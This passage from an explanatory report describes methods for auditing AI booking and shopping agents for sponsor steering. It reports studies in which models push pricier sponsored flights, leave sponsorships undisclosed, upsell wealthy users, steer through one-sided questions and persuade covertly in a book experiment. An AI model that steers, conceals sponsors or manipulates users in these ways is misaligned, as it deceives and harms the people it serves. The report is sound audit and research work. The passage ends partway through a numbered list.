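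As in the reproduction, each model acted as a booking assistant and chose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper unsponsored one. Here, the unsponsored flight cost little more than half as much as the sponsored one. The hidden instructions encouraged the model to prioritize the sponsors but didn't require it to. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that a preference for one airline wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for sponsors. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

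Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording the sponsorship instruction in two ways did not change the results significantly. The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern, because the rate in the reproduction depended heavily on which model coded the replies.

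The 50% mark has no special meaning here. If a model would recommend the more expensive flight 5% of the time without a sponsorship instruction, a rate of 28% with one is a large shift. An auditor who copies this design should also run trials with the same flights and no sponsorship instruction, and report the difference in rates.

Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well-off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. This is partly defensible, since a richer traveller minds a high fare less. But paying nearly twice the price for a similar flight is still a bad deal, and a user who mentions a well-paid job probably wouldn't expect worse advice because of it.

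In another version, the researchers told the models the user's wealth and the size of the company's commission. They described the chance of a sponsored recommendation with the formula

$$P=\sigma\!\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. A large *β* means that the model's picks depend heavily on how much the extra cost matters to this user, and a large *γ* means that they depend heavily on what the company earns. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Some may not have responded to the commission because they already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time. An auditor shouldn't expect sponsored picks to rise steadily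 with the commission, even where a sponsorship deal is affecting them.

The models also promoted sponsors to users who had already decided. When the user asked to book a flight with a particular unsponsored airline, GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Across the models, replies that mentioned the alternative left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. So when an agent doesn't disclose a sponsor, an auditor can't treat that as evidence that the agent has no information about one.

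### Whose side the agent is on

Instructions can also tell an agent whose interests to serve. In another test, Wu and colleagues told models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or equally for both. Most models recommended the sponsored flight least often when told to serve the customer and most often when told to serve the company, though many models' rates stayed well above 0% in the first case and well below 100% in the second.

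Nearly all the versions made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight much more often, frequently in over 90% of replies, even when the instruction was to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning instead recommended it far less often, whatever the instruction. A company that writes "put the customer first" into its instructions therefore has to check whether the sentence works on its model.

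Wadi and Ma focus on the agent's role in a separate paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), they varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to, and their subtitle calls the resulting effect "role-induced sponsorship bias". The role is therefore another setting for an auditor to vary and report, because a result for "a shopping assistant helping a customer" may not hold for "the assistant of an online travel agency", even with the same model and flights.

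### From test instructions to a real product

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blogger at View from the Wing objects that Wu and colleagues' flight study only showed that language models follow instructions, and that this is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users. The blogger is right that the study isn't evidence of such steering, because Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves and their results describe what each model does when it receives them. But the study also showed that the models differed widely in how far they followed an instruction that was only a suggestion. That would be useful to a company choosing a model for a booking site, or to a regulator wondering how easily such a site could favour its sponsors.

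The word "sponsored" can have opposite effects depending on where it appears. As a tag on a product page, it made the models in ACES less likely to buy the product. In the instructions for the flight assistant, it came with encouragement to favour the sponsor, and most models did. An outsider who doesn't know what a company has told its agent can't be sure of the direction or size of the effect.

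Suppose the hotel auditor can query the travel assistant's underlying model through an API. The model names the partner chain in 24% of answers when the prompt doesn't mention sponsors, and in 50% when it includes a sponsorship instruction. The real assistant's rate of 35% lies between the two, so a milder instruction could explain it. But so could a list that puts the chain's hotels first, or complete price data for the chain and patchy data for its rivals. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the company gave the assistant a sponsorship instruction.

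If the assistant can browse the open web, the auditor can build a small booking site and send the assistant there. This test is closer to the real product because the company's own instructions stay in place while the auditor controls the listings. On half of the pages, the better-placed of two identical hotels would have the partner chain's name, and on the other half it would have an unconnected chain's. If the assistant favoured the partner's name, that would be a finding about the product and not just its model. The auditor could also send unaffiliated agents to the same pages. If they favoured the name just as much, general familiarity with the brand would be the more likely cause. This method doesn't work for an assistant that searches only its company's own database, because the auditor's hotels wouldn't be in it.

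## Using simulated users to test personalisation and the agent's questions

An auditor who can't add invented hotels to a company's database can still vary the user who makes the request. A *simulated user*, or sock puppet, can be an account, a profile or a scripted conversation that stands in for a real person. If two simulated users differ in only one trait and send the same request, a consistent difference between the hotels the agent recommends to them must come from that trait. The auditor also decides beforehand what each simulated user wants, so they can check whether the agent found the right hotel.

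### Building matched users

Suppose one simulated traveller is a surgeon from a rich suburb and another is a shop assistant from a poor one. If the travel assistant offers the surgeon a more expensive room, the cause could be the job, the income or the address. A *factorial design* separates these explanations by testing every combination of the traits, including a wealthy shop assistant and a surgeon with debts.

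Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, built 32 users this way, one for each combination of five two-level traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every user was called Alex, so names couldn't affect the answers. Each Alex with a high net worth had a counterpart in financial trouble who matched on the other four traits, which gave 16 pairs.

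Each Alex asked an agent for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. For each kind of decision, the agent searched a fixed set of 200 options, with flights from $91 to $883 and insurance from $85 to $1,350 a month. Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could only make a user pay more by recommending a more expensive option. Each flight request was for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable or one under $200. The researchers combined each of these four aims with five openings that revealed nothing about money, such as "I need to make a decision soon".

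They also varied how the agent could learn about the user. In one condition, it had no personal data. In the others, it had the whole profile in its instructions, could look up traits one at a time, or could open some or all of ten emails. Matched users' emails had identical subject lines but different contents. For example, "Your Annual Tax Filing" included capital gains of $847,000 for one Alex and wages of $31,400 for another. The 13 conditions with a profile or an inbox produced 324,480 trials across 13 models, 32 users, 20 requests per user and three kinds of decision. The condition without personal data brought the total to about 325,000.

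The researchers measured the effect of wealth as a gap between two average prices:

$$\Delta = E[p(r)\mid \theta_{\text{fin}}=\text{high}]-E[p(r)\mid \theta_{\text{fin}}=\text{low}]$$

Here *r* is the set of options the agent recommends, *p(r)* is their average price and *θ*_fin is the state of the user's finances.

One Alex's 20 requests are not independent, so the researchers averaged their results before comparing the 16 pairs. They then used a sign-flip test to check whether chance could explain the gaps. If finances made no difference, each pair's gap would be as likely to be negative as positive. Software can therefore try all 65,536 combinations of signs and count how often the average gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one. If all 16 gaps point the same way, only two combinations give an average gap that large.

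### What the agents did with the profile

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users in every kind of decision that produced usable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap, at $198, compared with $92 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap was $284 a month. The next table shows how the flight gap changed with the data available, averaged over all four aims.

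| What the agent could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trait in the profile | +$198 | +$177 | +$107 |
| Every trait except finances | +$4 | +$17 | −$11 |
| Every trait except employment | +$224 | +$197 | +$117 |
| Email subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | +$1 |
| Two emails | +$248 | +$175 | +$68 |
| All ten emails | +$59 | +$91 | +$23 |

Two of these rows are a check on the method. When the agent can't see the finances, or sees only subject lines, the two members of a pair look identical to it, so any measured gap is noise. Across all 13 models, the flight gaps in these two conditions ran from −$11 to +$17, so a gap of $198 is far too large to be noise. A hotel auditor can run the same check with two identical users, as the search-engine audits did with duplicate accounts.

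Priyanshu and colleagues also conclude that blocking financial data largely removes the disparity, but their design guarantees this result. Their simulated wealthy users are no more likely than the others to have senior jobs or live in expensive neighbourhoods, so once the finances are hidden, nothing else in the profile indicates their wealth. Among real people, wealth is correlated with job and address, so an agent could guess it from either. To test for this, the auditor should hide the finances and compare users with different jobs.

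Hiding other traits often widened the gap. Without employment data, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model gave more weight to the remaining financial data. Limiting access to the inbox could also widen the gap. Claude's flight gap was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten, probably because the agents looked for financial information first. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the two financial ones in 97% of trials, so it had no other emails to weigh against them. The size of the effect therefore depends on what the auditor puts in the test account. One revealing message in an otherwise empty inbox may produce a much larger gap than the same message among years of ordinary mail.

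An agent can also look at personal data without using it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of the trials with a full profile, yet its flight gap was only $13. A log of an agent opening a tax email doesn't prove that the email changed the agent's pick.

The condition without personal data shows how much each group's recommendations contributed to the gap. Compared with that baseline, the flights the agents recommended were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. Insurance was $172 a month more expensive for wealthy users and $14 a month cheaper for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. So the gap came mostly from the agents recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. This comparison is less certain than the gap itself, because the baseline has only 182 to 214 trials for each kind of decision. The imbalance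 may also have an innocent explanation, since an agent that already suggests cheap options when it knows nothing about the user has little room to go lower for a poor one.

A comparison with unaffiliated agents would probably have missed all this, because models from different companies treated the same users similarly, and an agent's upselling doesn't stand out if the others upsell the same people. Even among the wealthy users, the prices recommended by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.84.

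### When a more expensive option is clearly wrong

A wealthy traveller who asks for a flight may well be happier in business class, and someone behind on the rent may be grateful for a cheap seat. Comparing matched users can't show whether each was offered the best option for them, because wealth may change which option that is. Claude's $198 therefore shows that the agent treats rich and poor users differently, but not that it treats either of them badly.

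The request for the cheapest flight is much clearer, since the user has said what counts. For that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude. Claude had the larger gap across all requests, at $198, but Gemini was far worse at following a plain instruction. Most of Claude's gap must therefore come from users who asked for any flight or for a comfortable one, where a richer user might be glad of the more expensive seat. Reading the answer rarely helped users, because the models seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything against price. A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

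Even the gaps for the cheapest flight can't be read directly as gaps between single picks, because each agent returned five flights and the researchers averaged their prices. The next table shows two invented agents, each asked for the cheapest flight.

| Agent | User | Flights, in order | Average | First pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Poor | $91, $95, $99, $104, $111 | $100 | $91 |
| X | Wealthy | $91, $95, $99, $104, $611 | $200 | $91 |
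| Y | Poor | $91, $95, $99, $104, $611 | $200 | $91 |
| Y | Wealthy | $611, $91, $95, $99, $104 | $200 | $611 |

Agent X has a gap of $100 by the five-flight measure, although it puts the same $91 flight first for both users. The same measure shows no gap for Agent Y, even though a wealthy user who takes its first suggestion pays $520 more. Claude's $20 gap could come from an occasional expensive alternative further down the list, which would be harmless to someone who takes the first flight.

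To adapt the design, the auditor asks for one flight and uses its price as *p(r)*. A single price varies more than an average of five, so this takes more users or more repeats. When the request is for the cheapest option, the auditor can also record how much more the pick costs than the cheapest suitable one. This difference should be zero for every user, so the measure doesn't depend on comparing rich and poor users. The auditor does need to check that the pick exists. Some Gemini models made up item numbers so often that the researchers left out five of the 39 combinations of model and decision.

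Recording who owns each recommended option also helps auditors detect steering. Suppose the travel assistant recommends its partner chain in 45% of its answers to wealthy users who want the cheapest quiet hotel, and in 25% of its answers to poor users with the same request. Wealth is no reason to change the answer to that request, so the extra 20 percentage points are steering.

### Profiles with a known best match

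Few requests have as definite an answer as a request for the cheapest option. An auditor can create a definite answer by giving the simulated user needs or opinions that one option fits best. The Dutch data protection authority did this with voting advice shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025).

The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the political views of typical voters for each party and asked which parties suited them. It compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that match a voter's answers to 30 questions with the parties' positions. News reports differ on the test's scale. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 profiles for every party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog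 warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in total. The Al Jazeera article also says the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, a far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the green left and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the two parties' shares at 30% and 25%. Four other parties almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly.

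The 56% means little unless we know how often those two parties should have come first. If the authority used equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, for example, a perfect adviser would have put one of those two first in about 13% of cases. The exact matches are stronger evidence, because a voter who agrees with one party on everything should get that party however the adviser weighs the issues.

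There is no sign that anyone paid for these recommendations. Pollsters also expected the two winners to take the most seats, so the chatbots may simply have named the best-known party on the voter's side of politics. The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, offered a similar explanation. It doesn't explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since JA21 is a fairly young party with less press coverage. In Denmark, an analysis described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also found that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties. The Dutch test led the country's interior ministry to open talks with the large chatbot companies, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

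A hotel auditor can also construct exact matches. For each simulated traveller, the auditor chooses a target hotel and writes down needs that it meets better than any other suitable hotel. Half of the targets belong to the partner chain. The chain owns only 20% of the suitable hotels, so an assistant that made random mistakes would mostly pick independent ones. Suppose the assistant recommends a chain hotel to 30 of the 100 travellers whose best match is independent, but an independent hotel to only 10 of the 100 whose best match belongs to the chain. Random mistakes can't explain that pattern, though familiarity with a big brand could.

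### How a question can steer

Most travellers don't write out their needs so completely, so the agent has to ask, and its answer then depends on which question it chooses. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* illustrates the danger with two pairs of headphones, each scored from 0 to 10 on three features. The example doesn't name the first feature, so "sound quality" below is a stand-in.

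| Headphones | Price | Sound quality | Wearing comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Two users can each spend up to 160. User 1 gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. User 2 gives comfort a weight of 0.68, sound 0.22 and battery life 0.10. The agent asks both of them, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both honestly answer "wearing comfort", because each gives it more weight than battery life. B is much more comfortable, so the agent recommends B to both.

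To find out whether that was right, the researcher gave each product a value for each user:

$$U=\sum_j \theta_j\frac{v_j}{10}-\frac{\text{price}-\text{lowest price}}{400}$$

*θⱼ* is the user's weight for feature *j*, and *vⱼ* is the product's score on that feature. For user 1, the value of A is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760.

| User | Value of A | Value of B | Recommended | Better choice |
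|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.525 | B | A |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.801 | B | B |

The two conversations are identical word for word and end in the same pick, which is right for one user and badly wrong for the other. Nobody could tell which from the transcripts, because the weight each user puts on sound quality never came up. The agent's question compared comfort, B's strong point, with a feature on which the two products tie, and left out sound, A's strong point. If the agent had asked about sound and comfort, the two users would have given different answers and each could have received the better pair for them.

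### Testing whether a sponsor changes the question

The same paper tests whether a commercial motive can produce such questions. A model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote one question for each of 40 cases. Each case had two products and a simulated user whose preferences the model couldn't see. In a separate step, the model then recommended a product based on the user's request, the products, the question and the answer. The prompt for this step left out which product had a sponsor, so any shift in the recommendations had to come through the question.

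| Instruction to the model that wrote the question | Sponsored product picked | Average change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% | Baseline |
| The platform benefits from the sponsored product, but stay helpful | 40% | 0 |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% | −0.055 |

Mentioning the platform's interest didn't change any of the picks, and in 39 of 40 cases the model still asked about both of the features that separated the products. Explicitly instructing the model to leave something out made the pick worse for 12 users and better for none. By the formula's exchange rate, the average loss was equivalent to paying 22 more for the same product, but the researcher invented the formula, and it doesn't measure anyone's real satisfaction.

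The null result for the mild incentive is encouraging but weak. The 40 cases are 20 combinations of products and preferences, each with the sponsor on one side and then on the other. Even if those 20 were a random sample, seeing no changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. One model wrote all the questions from one version of the mild instruction, and the flight studies found that models differ greatly in how they respond to a sponsor. The 70% figure, like the results of those studies, shows only what a model does when somebody instructs it.

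Scoring a conversation only on whether the pick fits what the user said can miss wrong picks that result from what the agent didn't ask. In the experiment, another model judged 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It rated the pick as consistent with what the user had said in all 20, including five in which the user lost more than 0.05. When the same model judged whether the question had covered the trade-off between the products, it marked all 20 as failures.

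### Running the test over a whole conversation

An audit of a real agent can take over the experiment's main idea, which is to fix the user's preferences before the agent asks anything. In outline, the auditor does the following:

1. Write down each simulated user's weights and firm limits, then work out the best option from the real choice set.
2. Derive an honest answer to every comparison the agent might ask for. If the user gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and location 0.3, the answer to "Quiet or central?" is always "quiet", whichever agent asks and however late in the conversation.
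3. Decide how much the user volunteers. The simplest rule is to answer only the question asked and to reply "no strong preference" to anything the script doesn't cover.
4. List the trade-offs that separate the best option from its closest rivals.
5. Run the conversation several times with every agent, and score both the questions and the final pick.

The simulated user's answers depend on its preferences, not the turn number, so two agents can ask different questions and still face the same user. The experiment stopped after one question, so there is little evidence yet on how such effects build up over a longer exchange.

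The second step is harder for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the travel assistant asks, "Would you like to collect loyalty points?" A traveller who gives points a weight of 0.1 can honestly answer "yes", and the assistant may then look only at chains. A traveller with the same preferences could just as honestly say, "I wouldn't mind, but I care much more about quiet." The auditor can test both answers. If the assistant recommends the partner chain much more often after the short answer than after the long one, it is treating a minor preference as a major one, to its partner's advantage.

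The agent's questions need a separate score. In the next table, the best hotel for the user is independent and quieter than its closest rival, which belongs to the partner chain and offers points.

| Agent's question | What it can reveal | Who can gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is quiet or collecting points more important?" | The trade-off between the two hotels | Either hotel |
| "Would you like to collect loyalty points?" | The chain's advantage only | The chain |
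| "How important is quiet to you?" | The independent hotel's advantage only | The independent hotel |
| "Do you need Wi-Fi?" | Nothing, because both hotels have it | Neither |

If the assistant asks about the chain's advantages in 60% of conversations and about its rivals' advantages in 20%, it is gathering evidence for one side. Auditors can compare that ratio with the ratio for unaffiliated agents talking to the same simulated users. A single one-sided question is not suspicious, because an agent has to ask about something first.

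If the final pick is wrong, the auditor can check whether the questions or the selection caused it by giving the finished conversation and the same hotels to a different agent. In the experiment, a second recommender made the same choice as the first from all 120 saved sets of questions and answers, so the questions explained the difference between conditions. The auditor can also have the user state the missing preference at the end, such as "Quiet matters most to me." If the assistant then switches to the right hotel, it could have found that hotel earlier by asking the right question. The experiment suggests that this repair can work. When the researcher added a neutral second question wherever the first had left too much open, the average loss after one-sided questions fell to 0.0008, the same as with a neutral question from the start.

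### How closely simulated users resemble people

A scripted user answers every question truthfully and never loses patience. To see what real users do, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. These people obtained their data under European data protection law, or on the same terms elsewhere, and donated about 825,000 exchanges. The average conversation had six exchanges, so an auditor who sends one message and records one reply misses much of what these people saw.

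In the study's conversations with more than one exchange, participants followed a question or suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%. ChatGPT didn't offer one in the rest, so participants followed about 43% of the offers. Karnam and colleagues call this "steering", but they count every follow-up question, including those that serve the user well. Because people often ignore these questions, a script that always answers them will exaggerate their influence. It makes sense to add a second script in which the user ignores the question and repeats the request, and to report the two results separately.

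These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o labelled the exchanges and was right about three quarters of the time. The participants were also unusually active, with at least 100 conversations each. The share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o, so a script based on old logs may make simulated users follow suggestions too rarely.

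Simulated profiles are also much tidier than real ones. Participants in the ChatGPT study revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations, most often about places, family and friends, or health. An agent would have to infer their wealth from such hints, whereas the agents that advised Alex could read it in a labelled field or a tax email. The two levels of wealth in that experiment were also far apart. These two design choices make an effect easier to detect and probably larger than it would be for ordinary customers.

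Some auditors use a language model to play the user, which makes the conversations more natural. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites two 2026 papers for the view that such users are not reliable proxies for people in general. In its own small check, a model playing the user gave answers that matched the user's hidden preferences 24 times out of 24. This shows that the model could follow a script, but doesn't establish that it shopped like a person. Fixed answers are safer for scoring an agent's questions because the auditor knows they match the user's preferences.

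A scripted user can't imitate someone who doesn't yet know what they want. Real travellers may not realise they care about a balcony until they see one, and something the agent says may change how much each feature matters to them. Such travellers have no best hotel fixed in advance, and an agent that changes their mind may be helping or manipulating them.

Simulated users therefore provide good evidence of how an agent treats a particular kind of customer, but not of how many customers it treats that way. Suppose simulated users with very high incomes ask the travel assistant for the cheapest room, and it picks one that costs €40 a night more than the cheapest available. If 2% of its customers resemble them and make that request, the average overpayment across all customers is 80 cents a night.

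## Measuring whether people follow the pick and notice the steering

If the travel assistant books rooms itself, almost every shift in its picks changes the bookings. But if it only names a hotel, the traveller can ask for another or go back to a search page, and a biased pick does little harm if nobody follows it.

Suppose steering makes the assistant name the partner chain in 10 more answers out of 100, each time in place of an independent hotel. If 60% of users book the hotel it names, the chain gains 6 bookings per 100 requests, provided those six users would otherwise have booked elsewhere. Some of them might have found the chain anyway, so the full calculation is

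$$\text{shift in bookings}=\text{shift in picks}\times(f_1-f_0)$$

Here *f₁* is the share of users who book with the chain when the assistant names it, and *f₀* is the share of similar users who book with the chain when the assistant names an independent hotel. If *f₁* is 60% and *f₀* is 15%, the chain gains 10 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 4.5 bookings instead of 6. An auditor who only counts how many users book the named hotel measures only *f₁* and will overstate the effect.

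### What research on defaults suggests

Most evidence on how readily people accept an option chosen for them comes from research on *choice architecture*, the study of how presentation affects decisions. The closest analogue to a single pick is a default, an option that takes effect unless the person chooses another.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out form, which enrols people unless they object, with an opt-in form, which enrols only those who ask. The average effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, the default changed the choices of about 27 people in 100. That is the same kind of number as *f₁* − *f₀*, because it compares people's choices under opposite defaults.

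The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two went in the opposite direction. Defaults worked better in consumer choices, and when people were likely to read them as advice or as the status quo. An agent that says "my pick right now" is giving advice, and a product already in the basket may feel like the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that defaults worked better when switching took more effort, but few of the studies varied the effort. Effort could matter more with an agent that shows no alternatives.

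A named hotel isn't quite a default, because a traveller who does nothing gets no room. Travellers may also take longer to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took more time. Someone ordering batteries by voice will probably accept the pick more readily than a family choosing a holiday hotel.

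### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in *The effectiveness of nudging* and reported a small to medium average effect. They also found signs of publication bias, which inflates an average when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Two replies argued that this bias accounted for most or all of the effect: *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the averages as Cohen's *d*. The last column covers nudges that change how a choice is structured, including defaults.

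| Analysis of the same data | All nudges | Structural nudges |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for bias | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, all results | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01 to 0.08 | Not reported |

After the correction, it is unclear whether structural nudges work. The interval around 0.12 runs from 0 to 0.43. In a yes-or-no choice that would otherwise split about evenly, that means a nudge changes the choices of between 0 and 21 people in 100. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own data for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

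Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. The corrections behind them assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average, which implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did little and a few did a lot. Using only the positive results and a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Leaving out the negative results raises the average, so this estimate doesn't support the original 0.43. The analysis still shows that some nudges could work well even if the average is near zero.

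The size of a nudge's effect also depends on who runs the trial. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8.7 percentage points for nudges in academic journals and 1.4 for trials by two government units. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that such averages are often meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable. That seems right for a hotel audit. This literature has no number for *f₁* − *f₀*, so the auditor has to measure it with people who use an agent.

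### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, come closest to measuring this. In two preregistered experiments in January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

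A randomly chosen fifth of the displayed books had a "sponsor", so without any promotion participants would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page put sponsored books in the first two of every ten places. The chat assistant retrieved five books at a time and put the sponsored one first. In one condition, it described all five neutrally. In the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these had no further conditions, one added an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one added an instruction to hide what it was doing.

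| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Share of other choices moved | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

The third column converts the published rates into something closer to a follow rate. Without persuasion, 80 of every 100 participants would have chosen an unsponsored book. Persuasion raised sponsored choices from 20 to about 61, so it moved about 41 of those 80, or roughly half, assuming it led nobody to switch away from a sponsored book.

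Placement alone had little effect. Putting the sponsored book first in the chat raised its share above 20%, but not significantly above the rate on the search page. Language models that shop on their own can react much more strongly to position, so an auditor can't use an agent's response to a list to predict how a person would respond.

People's choices depended on the wording, and the five models were about equally persuasive. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about one of its rivals, and they added caveats or warnings to the rivals' descriptions far more often. Those caveats and flat descriptions of the rivals were the features most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book, ahead of praise for it. The association may not be causal, because the models adapted their wording to each conversation. But an auditor can count words and caveats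 in ordinary transcripts, and in the neutral chat the descriptions of sponsored and other books were nearly indistinguishable.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran three weeks apart, with separate groups of about 400 people. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half the participants given them still chose a sponsored book.

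Research on defaults has found similar results. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications and found that telling people about a nudge did not weaken its effect on behaviour, and on average strengthened it. The strengthening disappeared when the analysis included only studies with a no-nudge control group. Nearly all the evidence came from online or laboratory studies, and 88% of the effects involved defaults.

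### Why complaints and satisfaction scores are weak detectors

To test whether people notice steering, the book experiment asked participants, after they had chosen, whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

Only 22.3% of people noticed bias under open persuasion, and 14.6% under concealed persuasion. Those who noticed usually identified the right book. The published scores imply that about 12% of people who used the search page also reported bias, although they chose sponsored books barely more often than chance. An auditor comparing reports of bias between the concealed-persuasion and search groups would need roughly 2,500 people per group to distinguish 14.6% from 12% at the usual 80% power. Comparing how often the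 same groups chose sponsored books, 40.7% against 22.4%, would take about 100 per group.

Satisfaction scores were misleading. Participants in every chat condition rated the experience higher than those who used the search page, so ranking the systems by satisfaction would have put the chat agent that concealed its persuasion ahead of ordinary search.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Depending on the condition, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and no two conditions differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction, because people kept sponsored books about as often as others kept theirs. That is a generous reading, since most people in every condition preferred $1 to a book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money. People who care so little about a choice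 may be easy to sway and have little to regret. The groups were also small enough that the comparison could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

Participants were also unlikely to feel regret because the sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored books suited them about as well as the others did. Steering a guest toward a hotel that costs €40 more harms them, but they may be just as content if they never see the cheaper room.

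After the researchers told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition and by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, but barely changed on the search page. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. An auditor who wants to know whether users mind being steered therefore has to tell them what happened and then offer them the choice again.

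### What a single-pick experiment would need

Participants in the book experiment always saw several options, so its main results don't carry over directly to an agent that names only one. Being first among five visible books is very different from being the only one, so the weak effect of placement doesn't apply. The strong effect of persuasion may not apply either, since it seems to have relied partly on criticizing the alternatives, which a single-pick agent never mentions. The preference survey in the 2022 Alexa audit doesn't measure how people respond to a single pick, because it showed them both products. The follow-up suggestions that Karnam and colleagues found in real ChatGPT logs steered conversations rather than purchases.

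A single-pick version for hotels could work as follows:

1. For each participant's request, find two hotels that meet it equally well, one from the partner chain and one independent.
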